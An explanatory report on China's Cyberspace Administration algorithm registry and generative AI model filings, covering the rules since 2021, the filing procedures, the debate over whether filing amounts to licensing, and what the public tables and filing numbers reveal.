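# China's algorithm registry and generative AI filings as a source of information

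## The regulator, the rules and the published lists

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), requires companies to file records of many of their algorithms and AI services. It publishes the records it has accepted in tables that anyone can download. Each row in the table of generative AI services gives the name of a model, the organisation that filed it, the place where it filed and a filing number. DataGuidance's *China* (2024) noted these columns when the first table came out. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reported that the entries include DeepSeek and Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot. Other tables cover recommendation algorithms, which decide what a user sees next in a feed or a shop, and "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound or video.

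The United States and China doubt each other's promises about AI, and there are few official records for checking them. A government list that ties named systems to named companies is one such record, which makes it useful to foreign researchers and officials. Many Western commentators have nonetheless ignored the rules that produce it. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) says he thinks this leaves a blind spot, because the requirements shape what Chinese companies build and export, despite the common argument that they are meaningless because the Communist Party can disregard its own regulations whenever it likes. That argument is even weaker against the lists, because outsiders can still learn from them which companies offered which systems, even if the leadership later sets a rule aside.

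### The CAC and the practice of filing

The CAC is one office with two names. As a Party organ it is the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and as a state body it is what English speakers call the CAC and Chinese writers shorten to 国家网信办. Both names appear at the foot of its notices, including the latest on generative AI, 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Its original job was controlling online content. Sheehan describes it as the clear leader among the Chinese agencies that regulate AI, though in 2023 he thought its lead might become less secure as regulation moved from content to the underlying technology, where the Ministry of Science and Technology has a claim to lead. Other ministries co-sign most of the CAC's AI rules, and offices in each province do much of the daily work.

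The filing procedure is called *beian* (备案), "placing on record". A company submits prescribed information and receives a number once the authority accepts the record. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), a comparison of the Chinese and British registers, points out that the practice was part of Chinese administration long before it was applied to algorithms. Websites also need a filing, and the CAC's own site shows its number at the bottom of the page, 京ICP备14042428号, in which 备 is the first character of *beian*. The regulator therefore chose a procedure for algorithms that every Chinese internet company already knew. The name suggests a simple notification, but the procedure for generative AI has become much more demanding.

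### The rules in order

On 17 September 2021, the CAC and eight other bodies issued a set of guiding opinions, the first document to extend filing to algorithms. The opinions set general aims for governing online algorithms through 2024. They did not directly bind any company, but they proposed a filing system. Pi and colleagues quote a passage in which the issuing bodies promise to severely punish violations found through filing. The authorities therefore intended from the outset to use the records to help find offenders.

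The provisions on algorithmic recommendation introduced binding duties. The CAC and three other agencies released them on 31 December 2021 and they took effect in March 2022, so writers date them to either year. Sheehan traces their origin to 2017, when the Party turned against ByteDance's news apps because algorithms had replaced editors in setting the agenda for millions of readers. Public anger over delivery riders' working conditions and over price discrimination later led to a broader text. Article 24 created the algorithm filing, which applies to providers whose services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity", a test that in practice takes in most services open to the public. These providers have ten working days from the start of the service to fill in an online form. 广州市工业和信息化局's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for companies from Guangzhou's industry bureau,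 quotes the required items: the provider's name, the form of service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and "content for publication". Companies therefore write the algorithm descriptions in the public tables themselves.

The Chinese title of the self-assessment report contains the word *anquan* (安全), which, as Sheehan notes, means both "security" and "safety". English versions pick one or the other. Pi and colleagues write "security self-assessment" for the report but "Basic Safety Requirements" for the 2025 national standard on generative AI, although the Chinese has *anquan* in both. An English reader who sees "AI safety" may think of accidents or of systems that escape human control, and one who sees "security" will think of hackers or the state. A Chinese official can mean any of these by *anquan*, as well as forbidden political content. Readers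 therefore can't learn much about what an assessment covers from its label and have to look at the tests it includes.

The CAC and two ministries next issued the deep synthesis provisions, 国家网信办's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), on 25 November 2022, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. They responded to worries about deepfakes, for which, according to Sheehan, the technology company Tencent had popularised the blander term "deep synthesis". The provisions' main addition to the filing system is Article 19, under which the company that runs a service for users must file, and so must the company that supplies the technology behind it, the "technical supporter". In a client note, the law firm Han Kun (汉坤, 2023) read this to mean that the makers of both the application and the underlying model had to file. The firm also noted that the filing portal placed deep synthesis under "generation and synthesis",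 an existing category in the earlier 2022 provisions, which ended an argument among lawyers about whether the two differed.

OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the CAC issued those provisions. The regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and a markedly milder final version in July. The final version, 国家网信办's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), is known in English as the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Six other government bodies approved it, and it took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires providers who meet the same public opinion test to carry out a security assessment and complete an algorithm filing under the 2022 provisions.

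Read literally, that sentence only refers companies to the older online form, but a separate procedure for models developed under it. In this procedure, now known as the model filing, a company applies through its provincial office, which passes the case up to the national CAC. Pi and colleagues describe a "de facto" dual system, in which the algorithm filing covers what a service does to its users and the model filing covers the model itself, including its training data and safety measures. A lighter local procedure, the application registration (*dengji*, 登记), applies to products that directly use a model somebody else has already filed. A chatbot company can thus encounter three procedures with similar names, which news reports often confuse.

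*中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of the field by three Han Kun lawyers, describes two later sets of rules that relate indirectly to the filings. Labelling measures in force since September 2025 require platforms that distribute apps to check whether an app generates content and whether it labels that content properly. Trial measures on ethics review from March 2026 require outside experts to re-examine certain high-risk projects, such as algorithms able to steer public opinion, but a company may skip this second examination if it has already completed a CAC filing that included an ethics review.

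The newest rules are interim measures on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026. They cover products that imitate a person's character, thinking and speech to offer lasting emotional contact, such as AI companions, virtual partners and some counselling apps. They do not cover ordinary customer service bots or work assistants. According to 解 and colleagues, the events that require a provider to send a security assessment to its provincial office include launching such a service and reaching one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Their summaries of the earlier filing rules contain no such numerical threshold. They mention no new kind of filing, and these products seem to go through the ordinary model filing, since the CAC listed one of them among the newly filed services in its November 2026 notice. A further draft, on "digital humans" such as virtual presenters,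 went out for public comment in April 2026.

These are all rules or guidance from government departments, which rank below national laws. China has no general AI law, though in 2023 Sheehan expected one "in the years ahead". In July 2026 a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said the commission would speed up the legislative process, according to 钛媒体's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. On 3 November another commission official, Wang Ruomeng, said work would speed up on a "basic and comprehensive" law that would sum up China's experience of governing AI, as 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported. The legislature's standing committee met that week, but its proposed agenda, set out in 新华网's *赵乐际主持召开十四届全国人大常委会第七十四次委员长会议* (2026), included no AI law. The only item on AI was an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. A law therefore seems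 some way off. If it does build on past experience, as Wang said, it will probably keep the filings in some form, because each new rule since 2022 has relied on them.

### Where the lists appear

The rules have left behind several sets of lists, and no single place holds them all in searchable form.

The oldest list covers recommendation algorithms. The CAC began publishing accepted filings on its website in August 2022, in batches, as Word documents. According to Pi and colleagues, the public fields are the name and category of the algorithm, the company, the product that uses it, its main purpose and the filing number. Visitors can't search or filter the entries on the site, so to count a company's filed algorithms they must first download the batches and combine them. Britain's register of government algorithms, by contrast, lets visitors search by organisation, function or region.

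Deep synthesis algorithms have their own list, in the same style. The first batch appeared in June 2023, and TechNode's *China's cyberspace administration launches register for AI services* (2023) counted 41 companies on it, including affiliates of ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The batches are numbered and now appear roughly every two months. A timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Published fifth CAC domestic deep synthesis service algorithm filing list* shows the eleventh on 19 May 2025 and the twelfth on 14 July, followed by others in September, November and January 2026. Many generative AI products appear both here and in the table of model filings, because Article 17 also requires the algorithm filing.

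The CAC lists model filings in a table that it opened on 2 April 2024 and has kept on the same web page since. Its later notices link to that page, and the Guangzhou guide refers companies to it for updates, so the date at the top doesn't show how recent the contents are. The CAC publishes new totals every two months. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records a notice of 17 March 2026 for January and February, and the notice of 20 November covers September and October. The November notice reports 133 new filings and 224 new application registrations, which brought the totals to 1,245 and 955 respectively. It also mentions that one service's filed details had changed, but its text does not name the service.

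The CAC occasionally publishes outside its regular schedule. On 23 September 2026 it separately announced three generative AI services that run on mobile phones, including YOYO Claw, according to 第一财经's *网信中国：3款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* (2026). The November notice again lists three phone-based services separately from the other new filings. The regulator has started to sort its announcements by type of product, as it did with these services and the human-like service. It had little reason to do this when nearly everything on the list was a chatbot or an image generator.

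Provincial and city offices also publish lists, sooner but less regularly than the national regulator. They handle the application registrations, so their notices are the first place to look for those. Beijing announces filings and registrations separately. Its notice of 19 August 2026, reprinted in 北京日报's *北京：新增20款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), added 20 filed services, and its notice of 19 November added 106 registered ones, according to 界面's *北京市新增106款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). Guangdong announced 3 new filings on 11 November and 36 more on 24 November, according to 第一财经's *广东省新增36款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). The latest national notice stops at 31 October, so a reader who relied on it alone would miss both Guangdong batches until the next one, due in January 2027 if the usual schedule holds. Dating a service closely therefore requires following the local offices, most easily through the Chinese press,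 which reports their announcements the same day.

The CAC also tells providers to show, in a prominent place or on the product's information page, which filed or registered service an application uses, including the model's name and its filing or registration number. Where a company complies, a user can look up an app's model in the published tables and find the company responsible for it.

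## Whether a filing is a notice or a licence

A filing number in the published tables shows that officials accepted a company's record. How much an outsider can conclude from that depends on what else the officials could have done. Under a notice system, the authority only receives information, and the company can carry on even if the authority objects. Under a registration system, officials also check that the papers are complete before they record them and issue a number. Under a licence system, the company may not start until the authority agrees, and the authority can refuse because it objects to the product itself. If the model filing were only a notice, the 1,245 services in the CAC's table would be those whose makers had sent in the forms, but if it works as a licence, officials could have kept each of them off the market and chose not to.

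Chinese law treats filing and licensing as different things. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes filing systems for construction projects, books and even the colour of cars, which create a record for the government and are explicitly not licences. On the early Chinese internet, non-commercial websites had to file and commercial ones needed a licence. The legal scholar 王由海 (2023), in *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径*, cites a count of about 110 laws and 270 administrative regulations that involve filing. In his view, a filing duty forbids nothing and only obliges people to supply information so that an authority can supervise them. But he also lists "filing-style licensing" (备案式许可) among the practices that harm businesses. The existence of this term suggests that officials had often turned filings into licences, so the word *beian* (filing) alone doesn't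 establish what the CAC does.

### The three procedures, step by step

A company completes the algorithm filing entirely online. It first decides whether its service meets the public opinion test. In *企业如何正确认识算法备案？*, two lawyers at the firm Guantao advise clients to read that test broadly. According to Sabio's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?*, a guide from the consultancy AppInChina, the company then files details about itself and the staff responsible, followed by an entry for each product. One model can need two entries. For example, Baidu filed its Ernie model once as the provider of a consumer app and once as the technical supporter of products for businesses.

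Article 25 of the 2022 provisions then gives officials thirty working days to check the submission. If the papers are complete, they must accept the filing, issue a number and publish it; otherwise they must decline and explain why. The company has to report later changes within ten working days and cancel the filing within twenty if it ends the service.

On paper, officials can reject a filing because it is incomplete, but not because they dislike the product. They also can't delay a launch, because companies have until ten days after launch to file. In practice the procedure is somewhat stricter. Pi and colleagues found that some app stores now ask for an algorithm filing number before they list a new app, so a company that depends on those stores has to file before it launches. Sabio adds that foreign-invested companies can struggle to get approval. Foreign ownership should make little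 difference if officials only check that the file is complete, so they probably use some discretion.

The model filing is far more demanding. The fullest account is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk. It draws on official documents, Chinese legal commentary and interviews between April and June 2024 with several lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. Sabio's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a second AppInChina guide, from August 2026, describes much the same process.

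The company must first ask the CAC office in the province where it is registered for the current requirements, because no public national checklist covers every province. It then submits its documents, including the results of its own safety tests, and opens test accounts so that officials can use the model before the public does. Some of the lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced this testing to other organisations, which they did not name. The company also needs a technician on hand to answer questions. According to Sabio, one common cause of delay is a safety control that is described in the company's documents but missing or ineffective in the product.

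When officials object to the model's answers, the company fine-tunes the model, training it further to change how it responds, and the officials test it again. This can take several rounds and ends only when the CAC is satisfied. The provincial office then passes the case to the national CAC, which publishes the filing's number once the filing succeeds. Officials seem to keep talking to providers after launch, much as they do to social media platforms.

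The accounts conflict on some of these steps. Some of Bit Wise's sources said that companies start the process themselves, while others said that the CAC asks for a model filing after it has seen the algorithm filing. Some said that provincial offices test models, and others said that they only forward documents. Practice may differ between provinces, and the lawyers agreed that it kept changing, so one company's experience in Beijing in early 2024 is weak evidence of what another company experienced in Guangdong a year later.

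The application registration stays with the local office. The products it covers usually use another provider's filed model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Pi and colleagues describe the registration as mainly record-keeping, without prior approval of the substance. Sabio warns that it is lighter but not automatic, since the product's provider is still responsible for its own content controls and complaint channels.

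Which procedure applies depends on who controls the model. A company that writes its own instructions for a filed model can usually register. A company that changes the model's weights, the numerical values learned in training, or runs an open-source model on its own servers will probably need the full filing. A start-up can therefore avoid the harder procedure by building on another company's filed model, but it then depends on that company's model and filing.

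### Zhang and Sheehan

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy disagree about whether this system works as a notice or a licence. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the requirement had become less stringent since late 2023, and that many AI firms now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices instead of obtaining a licence before launch. She based this on interviews with lawyers and legal scholars in Hong Kong in December 2023. Sheehan, in the 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, wrote that regulators had begun to run the process "more like a licensing regime" by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

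Zhang and Sheehan disagree less about 2023 than these passages suggest. Zhang also calls the original rule a licensing requirement, and says China is the only country to have one for such services. Both therefore think that officials decided who could launch in the autumn of 2023. Zhang believes that officials then loosened control, while Sheehan describes a procedure that was becoming more formal, as informal exchanges between companies and regulators gave way in October 2023 to a draft standard with specific tests.

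Zhang's reading is part of a larger argument that China's AI rules mainly signal support for the industry. She points out that 11 firms, including Baidu and SenseTime, received approval on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. That speed suggests that the government wanted these products on the market, but it doesn't show that officials had given up the power to refuse, since the firms were still waiting for permission.

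The legal texts favour reading a filing as a notice rather than a licence. They are good evidence of how the algorithm filing works but poor evidence of how the model filing works, because they don't mention it as a separate procedure. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the offline part of the model filing, which involves repeated consultations and testing with local offices. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said that the practice had started first and formal law might follow.

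The interviews support Sheehan. Several months after Zhang spoke to her lawyers, other lawyers were still describing tests before launch and repeated corrections. The evidence is limited because Bit Wise spoke to only a few lawyers, whose clients may have had harder cases than most, and because Sheehan commented on a draft of the article. Still, the main finding is that officials could use the model before the public did and keep it offline if they disliked what they saw, and lawyers who handle filings could hardly get that procedure wrong.

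The lawyers Zhang interviewed may still have been partly right, since the application registration now roughly involves registering with a local office without waiting for a national decision. They may have seen an early form of it, or been thinking of companies that needed only the algorithm filing. If so, the requirement had eased for firms that built on other people's models, while firms with their own models still faced a review. Zhang doesn't say which kind of firm the lawyers meant, so this is only a plausible way to reconcile the two accounts.

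Chinese scholars also disagree about what kind of official act a filing is. 刘田龙 (2025) argues in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* that the law should treat the algorithm filing as a "factual" act, which records information and changes nobody's rights. 王由海 rejects that label for administrative filings in general and considers them official acts whose form the law has not yet fixed. The answer could matter to a company stuck in review, because officials' handling of a filing is hard to challenge if the law does not count it as a decision.

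A 2025 article on generative AI filings, *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, recommends more basic protections. It says the law should confirm that officials must receive applications and review their form, and that applicants should be told clearly what they have to correct. These recommendations suggest that officials do not already do these things reliably.

On this evidence, the model filing works as a licence, although the law doesn't call it one. Officials can hold back a product, as a licensing authority could, but applicants lack the protections that usually come with a licence, such as a fixed deadline and a reasoned refusal that they can appeal. The algorithm filing is an ordinary registration, though app stores have made it somewhat harder to postpone. The application registration is also mostly a registration, though local offices appear to have some room to ask for more.

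### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, said in August 2024 that the agency would improve the model filing process and lower companies' compliance costs. One of Bit Wise's lawyers had heard that the agency was struggling with the number of filings and was considering a risk-based system, in which only high-risk models would go through the full review. The CAC had already relaxed its security assessments for data exports in spring 2024, partly for the same reason.

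Sabio's account, from two years later, describes no such division by risk. It still describes live testing and correction for public services whose providers develop, modify or host the model themselves. The changes seem to be in the speed of review and the share of products that avoid it.

The clearest official figure comes from Beijing, where city officials said at a press conference in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months with the help of one-on-one guidance for companies (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Beijing had by then completed 216 model filings, more than anywhere else in the country. Sabio says that a full filing can take several months, especially if the model needs repeated testing, and that there is no national time limit. Both may be right, because an average hides the slow cases, a consultancy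 may count weeks of preparation that an official would leave out, and Beijing's office has the most practice. Even Beijing's improved average is longer than the thirty working days, or about six weeks, that the 2022 provisions allow for an algorithm filing.

The number of acceptances has risen every year. The table combines annual figures from a later Carnegie Endowment paper on the cycles of Chinese AI policy and from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) with the totals in the CAC's November 2026 notice.

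| Period | Model filings accepted | Application registrations |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | 105 for 2023 and 2024 together |
| 2024 | 238 | |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 520 |

Acceptances of model filings thus rose from about 20 a month in 2024 to about 50 a month in 2026. The Carnegie Endowment paper, which had figures only up to 2024, interpreted the acceleration as a sign that the CAC had grown confident of controlling what chatbots say. It also describes a "slight regulatory easing" and suggests this may be because a chatbot's error on a forbidden subject misleads one user, while a social media post can reach millions.

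Easing is only one possible explanation for the figures. More companies may have applied, and they may have been better prepared because they now know which tests to expect. The CAC doesn't publish the number of applications, so outsiders can't tell whether a given model is more likely to pass than it was in 2024.

Registrations outnumbered filings in the first ten months of 2026, most clearly in September and October, so most newly listed products no longer go through the full review. The CAC seems to have reduced its workload by exempting products that reuse a model it has already examined, whatever their risk. This is simpler to administer than ranking products by risk, but officials may look only briefly at a sensitive product if it runs on a filed model.

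Local governments have their own reasons to help companies pass the review. Beijing's officials presented their total as an achievement, and Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers subsidies of up to one million yuan for each registered algorithm. An official who coaches an applicant to pass is hardly a neutral examiner, though the need for coaching suggests that the review is more than a formality.

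Checks outside the CAC have made the requirement harder to evade. According to the China chapter of Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), app stores must now verify compliance before they list a service, and the CAC may take down unfiled public services. A company that treated the model filing as a notice, launching first and submitting the papers later, would run a considerable risk.

### What an entry means

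An entry in the model table means that officials had the opportunity to use the service and demand changes, and eventually decided that they had no further demands that justified keeping it offline. This is more than a company's own announcement would show, but it falls short of an endorsement because the entry doesn't record what officials tried, what they found or how many rounds of correction they required. A model that passed at once looks the same in the table as one that its makers retrained for half a year. Pi and colleagues, who studied the system's design, could not observe how regulators verify the technical material or whether they have the capacity to do so.

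Entries in the other tables support weaker conclusions. A row in the list of algorithms shows that a company submitted the required documents and officials accepted them. A registered application shows that a local office recorded a product built on a filed model. A reader who finds a chatbot only among the registrations should look for the underlying model's filing, because officials did most of their checking at that stage.

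A service's absence from the published filings is much harder to interpret. The government publishes successful filings and no failed ones, as Bit Wise points out. One of the lawyers went further and said a company can't really fail. If officials aren't satisfied, the company changes the model and tries again, which can go on for a long time without a refusal. The CAC may therefore have few formal rejections to publish even if it wanted to. A company that gave up after a year of corrections looks the same from outside as one that is still waiting or one that never applied.

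Counts of missing models can mislead for this reason. Zhang cites a remark by Baidu's founder, Robin Li, that companies had introduced 238 large language models in China by January 2024 and that only about 40 had approval. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr counted 305 models, of which about 45 per cent had filed. The CAC had not necessarily turned down the other 55 per cent, or about 168 models. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to offer them to the public. Even if all 60 were among the unfiled models, more than 100 would remain, and the tables don't show how many of those were under review, in use only inside companies, or abandoned after officials objected.

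## What companies tell the regulator and what the public sees

A company's filing gives the CAC far more information than the published tables show. The company writes a short text for publication, and only the CAC sees the rest of what it submits.

### Weibo's "hot search" entry

The CAC published its first thirty algorithm filings in August 2022, including some from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) found that each filing was usually a single page with short, general answers under six headings, such as "Algorithm Fundamentals" and "Algorithm Operating Mechanism". The answers contained almost no meaningful detail.

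Their example is the "hot search" feature of the social media platform Weibo, which ranks the topics attracting most attention. According to the filing, the algorithm adds three measures of popularity and multiplies the sum by a coefficient:

heat = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

Weibo's formula may well be accurate, but Sheehan and Du point out that somebody who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed it. The formula doesn't specify the period over which Weibo counts searches, how it puts searches and reposts on one scale, or how it calculates the coefficient. It also has no term for intervention by Weibo's staff. A user who suspected that Weibo had pushed a topic down the list couldn't use the formula to prove it.

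The six headings on these online registry pages differ from the six public fields that Pi and colleagues list, which seem to come from the downloadable tables. The Guangzhou guide supports this reading, since it tells companies to publish the algorithm's basic principle, operating mechanism, uses and purpose. It also requires companies with a deep synthesis filing to link to the published information from their website or app. A reader who has only the tables may therefore be missing a page about the algorithm, though Weibo's page suggests that such pages often add little.

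### The screenshots in the user manual

These pages contained almost nothing about how the algorithms worked. To find out whether companies gave the CAC more information, Sheehan and Du downloaded the user manual from the registry's landing page and studied its screenshots of the online form.

One screenshot showed a page titled "Detailed Algorithm Attribute Information", with fields for the name of every open-source and self-built dataset used to train the model and the specific source of the data. Companies also had to state whether the algorithm's inputs included biometric or other personal information. None of these answers appeared in the public versions. Another screenshot showed where companies upload their security self-assessment as a PDF, which the public can't open either.

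The manual gave the titles of further sections, "Algorithm Strategy" and "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism", but no pictures of those pages. It also didn't show what a self-assessment had to contain. Sheehan and Du thought the assessments might deal with control over public expression, because the regulation emphasised it and because some of the filed algorithms were tools for removing illegal content. They thought the assessments might also cover the misuse of generative models or adversarial attacks, in which someone designs an input to make a model fail. They couldn't tell whether the assessments were cursory or comprehensive. The screenshots are good evidence of what the CAC wanted to know in 2022, since they come from its own manual, but they can't show how fully companies answered.

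Pi and colleagues have since filled some of the gaps. They list the model's architecture, the algorithm's logic and the measures for reducing risk among the detailed attributes that companies submit. They also found that the CAC provides seven templates for the self-assessment, depending on the type of algorithm. All seven cover risk mitigation and the protection of users' rights. Companies that run recommendation, search or ranking algorithms must also describe how they keep content diverse. The template for scheduling algorithms, such as those that dispatch deliveries, requires an evaluation of the algorithm's decisions. Only the two generative AI templates, for service providers and for technical supporters, have a heading on data security. The templates determine which subjects a company must address, but a company could still address them briefly.

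### The two records compared

The online form has three blocks, for the company, the algorithm and the product. According to Han Kun, officials must accept the company's details before it can move on to the other two blocks. The company block includes a document on how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security, covering its internal organisation, rules and safeguards.

A model filing requires all this and more. The table combines the lists from Pi and colleagues and from the Guangzhou guide with the fields that Sheehan and Du found. The table's entries on the languages and scale of the training data come from Sabio.

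| Information | What the regulator receives | What the CAC publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Business licence, website filing or licence, internal security organisation and rules | Name; for model filings, also the place of filing |
| Responsible people | Identity documents of the legal representative and of the person responsible for the algorithm, that person's proof of employment, a signed commitment | Nothing |
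| Algorithm or model | Name, category, purpose, architecture, logic, risk controls | Name; for algorithm filings, also category, purpose and the company's short description |
| Training data | Names and sources of datasets; for model filings, also types, languages and scale | Nothing |
| Personal data | Whether inputs include biometric or other personal information | Nothing |
| Self-assessment | The full report, with more on data and model security for model filings | Nothing |
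| Product | Functions and how users reach them, platform, monthly active users, personalisation controls, protection of minors | Product name, for algorithm filings |
| Content controls (model filings only) | Rules for annotating data, blocked keywords, test questions | Nothing |
| Access (model filings only) | Test accounts and details of the API | Nothing |
| Filing number | The CAC issues it | The number |

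According to the Guangzhou guide, companies applying for an application registration submit much the same material as for a model filing, except that they don't need the security assessment report. Under the guide, they must also supply two kinds of test account, one with the company's moderation layer switched on and one with it off. Officials can put the same question to both. If only the moderated account refuses to answer, the refusal comes from a filter around the model rather than from the model's training. Nobody outside the review can make that comparison, because ordinary users can use only the filtered product.

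Companies submit the most material for the model filing, yet it produces the shortest public entry. The model table has no column for a model's purpose or how it works, while even the older algorithm tables include a line on purpose. Some of the secrecy is easy to explain. If the CAC published a company's blocked keywords, users could word their questions to avoid them, and the list would show which subjects are forbidden. Companies may also regard their choice of datasets as a trade secret. But these reasons hardly apply to a yes-or-no answer about biometric data.

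Pi and colleagues report that Britain, unlike China, now publishes both the basic and the detailed information that public bodies submit to its register of government algorithms. The detailed tier covers a system's architecture, performance, datasets and risks, but no regulator checks the answers. In 2022, for example, two English police forces published a record for a tool that grades the risk of further domestic abuse. They listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 the record still contained no assessment and no notice that the project was on hold. The British register gives the public more detail than China's does, but that detail may be wrong or out of date. Chinese officials have at least had the chance to question the filings from which the few public details are taken.

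### What a filing number encodes

The company writes every part of an entry except the filing number. *Seeking the next DeepSeek* (2025), a study by the research consultancy Trivium China, gathers the CAC's records on generative algorithms and models into one spreadsheet and includes enough of these numbers to compare them. The CAC is not known to have published a key to the numbers, so most of what follows is inferred from their patterns.

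The number of a model filing consists of the place of filing, the model's name and a date. For example, Beijing-MathGPT-20231016 belongs to a mathematics model from the education company TAL, filed in Beijing and dated 16 October 2023. Chinese names appear in Roman letters, as in ZheJiang-CaiNiaoWuLiuDaMoXing-20240116, the number of a logistics model from Alibaba's delivery company Cainiao. The dates are probably when officials accepted the filings. They can't be when the models entered the CAC's national table, which opened later, in April 2024.

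Algorithm filings have a longer, all-digit number. For example, 330110507206401240089 is the number for a dance-video generation algorithm from Alibaba's research institute, DAMO Academy. The full form also includes the characters 网信算备, short for "cyberspace administration algorithm filing", as Sabio shows with one of Alipay's numbers. The digits seem to divide as follows.

| Digits | Probable meaning | Evidence |
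|---|---|---|
| 330110 | Yuhang district, Hangzhou, in Zhejiang province | Matches China's standard code for the district |
| 507206401 | The company | Identical in another DAMO filing |
| 24 | The year 2024 | The other DAMO filing has 23 |
| 0089 | A serial number | Differs between filings by the same company |

TAL's algorithm filings follow the same pattern. The number of its tool for assessing Chinese and English learning, 110108667686801230015, begins with the code for Beijing's Haidian district and has the year, 23, before the last four digits. The year seems to be when a company filed, not when the CAC published the result. The number of a customer service chatbot from Alibaba's shopping site Tmall has 22 in the same position, but the first deep synthesis list didn't appear until June 2023.

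The serial number is harder to explain, but it may restart in each district or each batch. It can't be a count of DAMO's own accepted filings, since Trivium China found only 66 records for Alibaba and its affiliates together. It probably isn't a national count for the year either, because the 2024 numbers that Trivium China and Sabio print all end below 0100, and companies nationwide filed far more algorithms than that.

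A reader can find one company's algorithm filings by sorting the tables by the first fifteen digits of the filing number, even if the company's products have unrelated names. But the code identifies a legal entity, not a corporate group. DAMO, Tmall and Alibaba's office software company DingTalk have the same district code but different company codes. Sorting also doesn't work across the two tracks. TAL's number for MathGPT contains no company code, so a reader has to match company names to connect it with TAL's algorithm filings.

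Neither format includes a model's size or version, so readers can't tell from the number alone whether the MathGPT a student uses today is the model TAL filed in 2023.

### Code, weights and computing power

As far as outsiders have established, neither the public entry nor the confidential file contains source code or model weights. When the registry opened, some observers thought the filing requirement let the Chinese government inspect companies' algorithms or code directly, but Sheehan and Du found no sign of this in the manual, and other reporting supported them. The later lists of documents for model filings don't include code or weights. Officials can use the test accounts and API details to send a model questions and read its answers while the weights stay on the company's servers.

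The public tables contain nothing about computing power, and it is less certain whether companies report it to the regulator. Sabio, a consultancy, lists "computing resources" among the things that a model filing describes, along with the model's version, foundation model and training methods. But this is advice to clients, not the official form, which companies get from their provincial office. The phrase could also refer to the servers that run the finished service, which may be quite different from the ones that trained the model.

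The 2024 version of National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* set out the technical requirements before the 2025 national standard. It included a clause on assessing the security of the supply chain for a model's hardware and software. A company could hardly carry out that assessment without identifying its chips, but it wouldn't need to record how many it used or for how long.

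Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), an internal form for registering AI projects on campus, shows that more detailed questions are possible. It has fields for the number and manufacturer of the chips used in training. Staff who rent computing power must name the provider, state whether it is foreign, private or state-owned, and give the location, by province within China and by country or region abroad. Staff also report the amount of training text in tokens, the word fragments a language model processes, and list any foreign open-source data, such as Wikipedia. The form has a space for the underlying model's CAC filing number, so the university clearly had the national system in mind, but that doesn't show that the CAC asks the same questions.

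Even these answers would not be enough to calculate the total computing power used in training. One method multiplies the number of chips by their effective speed and the training time, and the university's form has no field for speed or time. A common shortcut for language models multiplies the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) by the number of training tokens and then by six. The form covers the tokens but not the parameters. The CAC may therefore hold descriptions of companies' hardware, but there is no evidence that it collects a figure for training compute.

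### Whether officials can use what they receive

Sheehan and Du concluded in 2022 that the CAC might lack the expertise to understand companies' submissions, which would make even detailed files of little use to it. They cited a report of a meeting at which ByteDance staff could explain themselves to CAC officials only by using metaphors and simpler terms. This is limited evidence, because it covers a single meeting and specialists in any field simplify for outsiders.

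Sheehan and Du also expected the registry to help officials learn. Officials had not known what information they lacked, and even a rough inventory of important algorithms would help them see where to demand more. Sheehan and Du compared this with China's early attempts to control the internet and social media, which many observers had called futile but became effective as officials came to understand the industry.

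The CAC's demands have since grown, much as they predicted. Pi and colleagues think the separate templates and the extra documents for large models show a sophisticated understanding of the technology, but they doubt that the authorities can fully verify what companies submit. A few specialists can write a good template, but checking the answers takes many more people, and the registry held 5,822 algorithms by November 2025.

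Officials read at least some of the material. Han Kun reported in 2023 that an algorithm filing usually took two to three months, well beyond the thirty working days in the rules, because officials often sent papers back for correction. The corrections show that officials check the documents, though a missing signature would be enough to cause such a delay.

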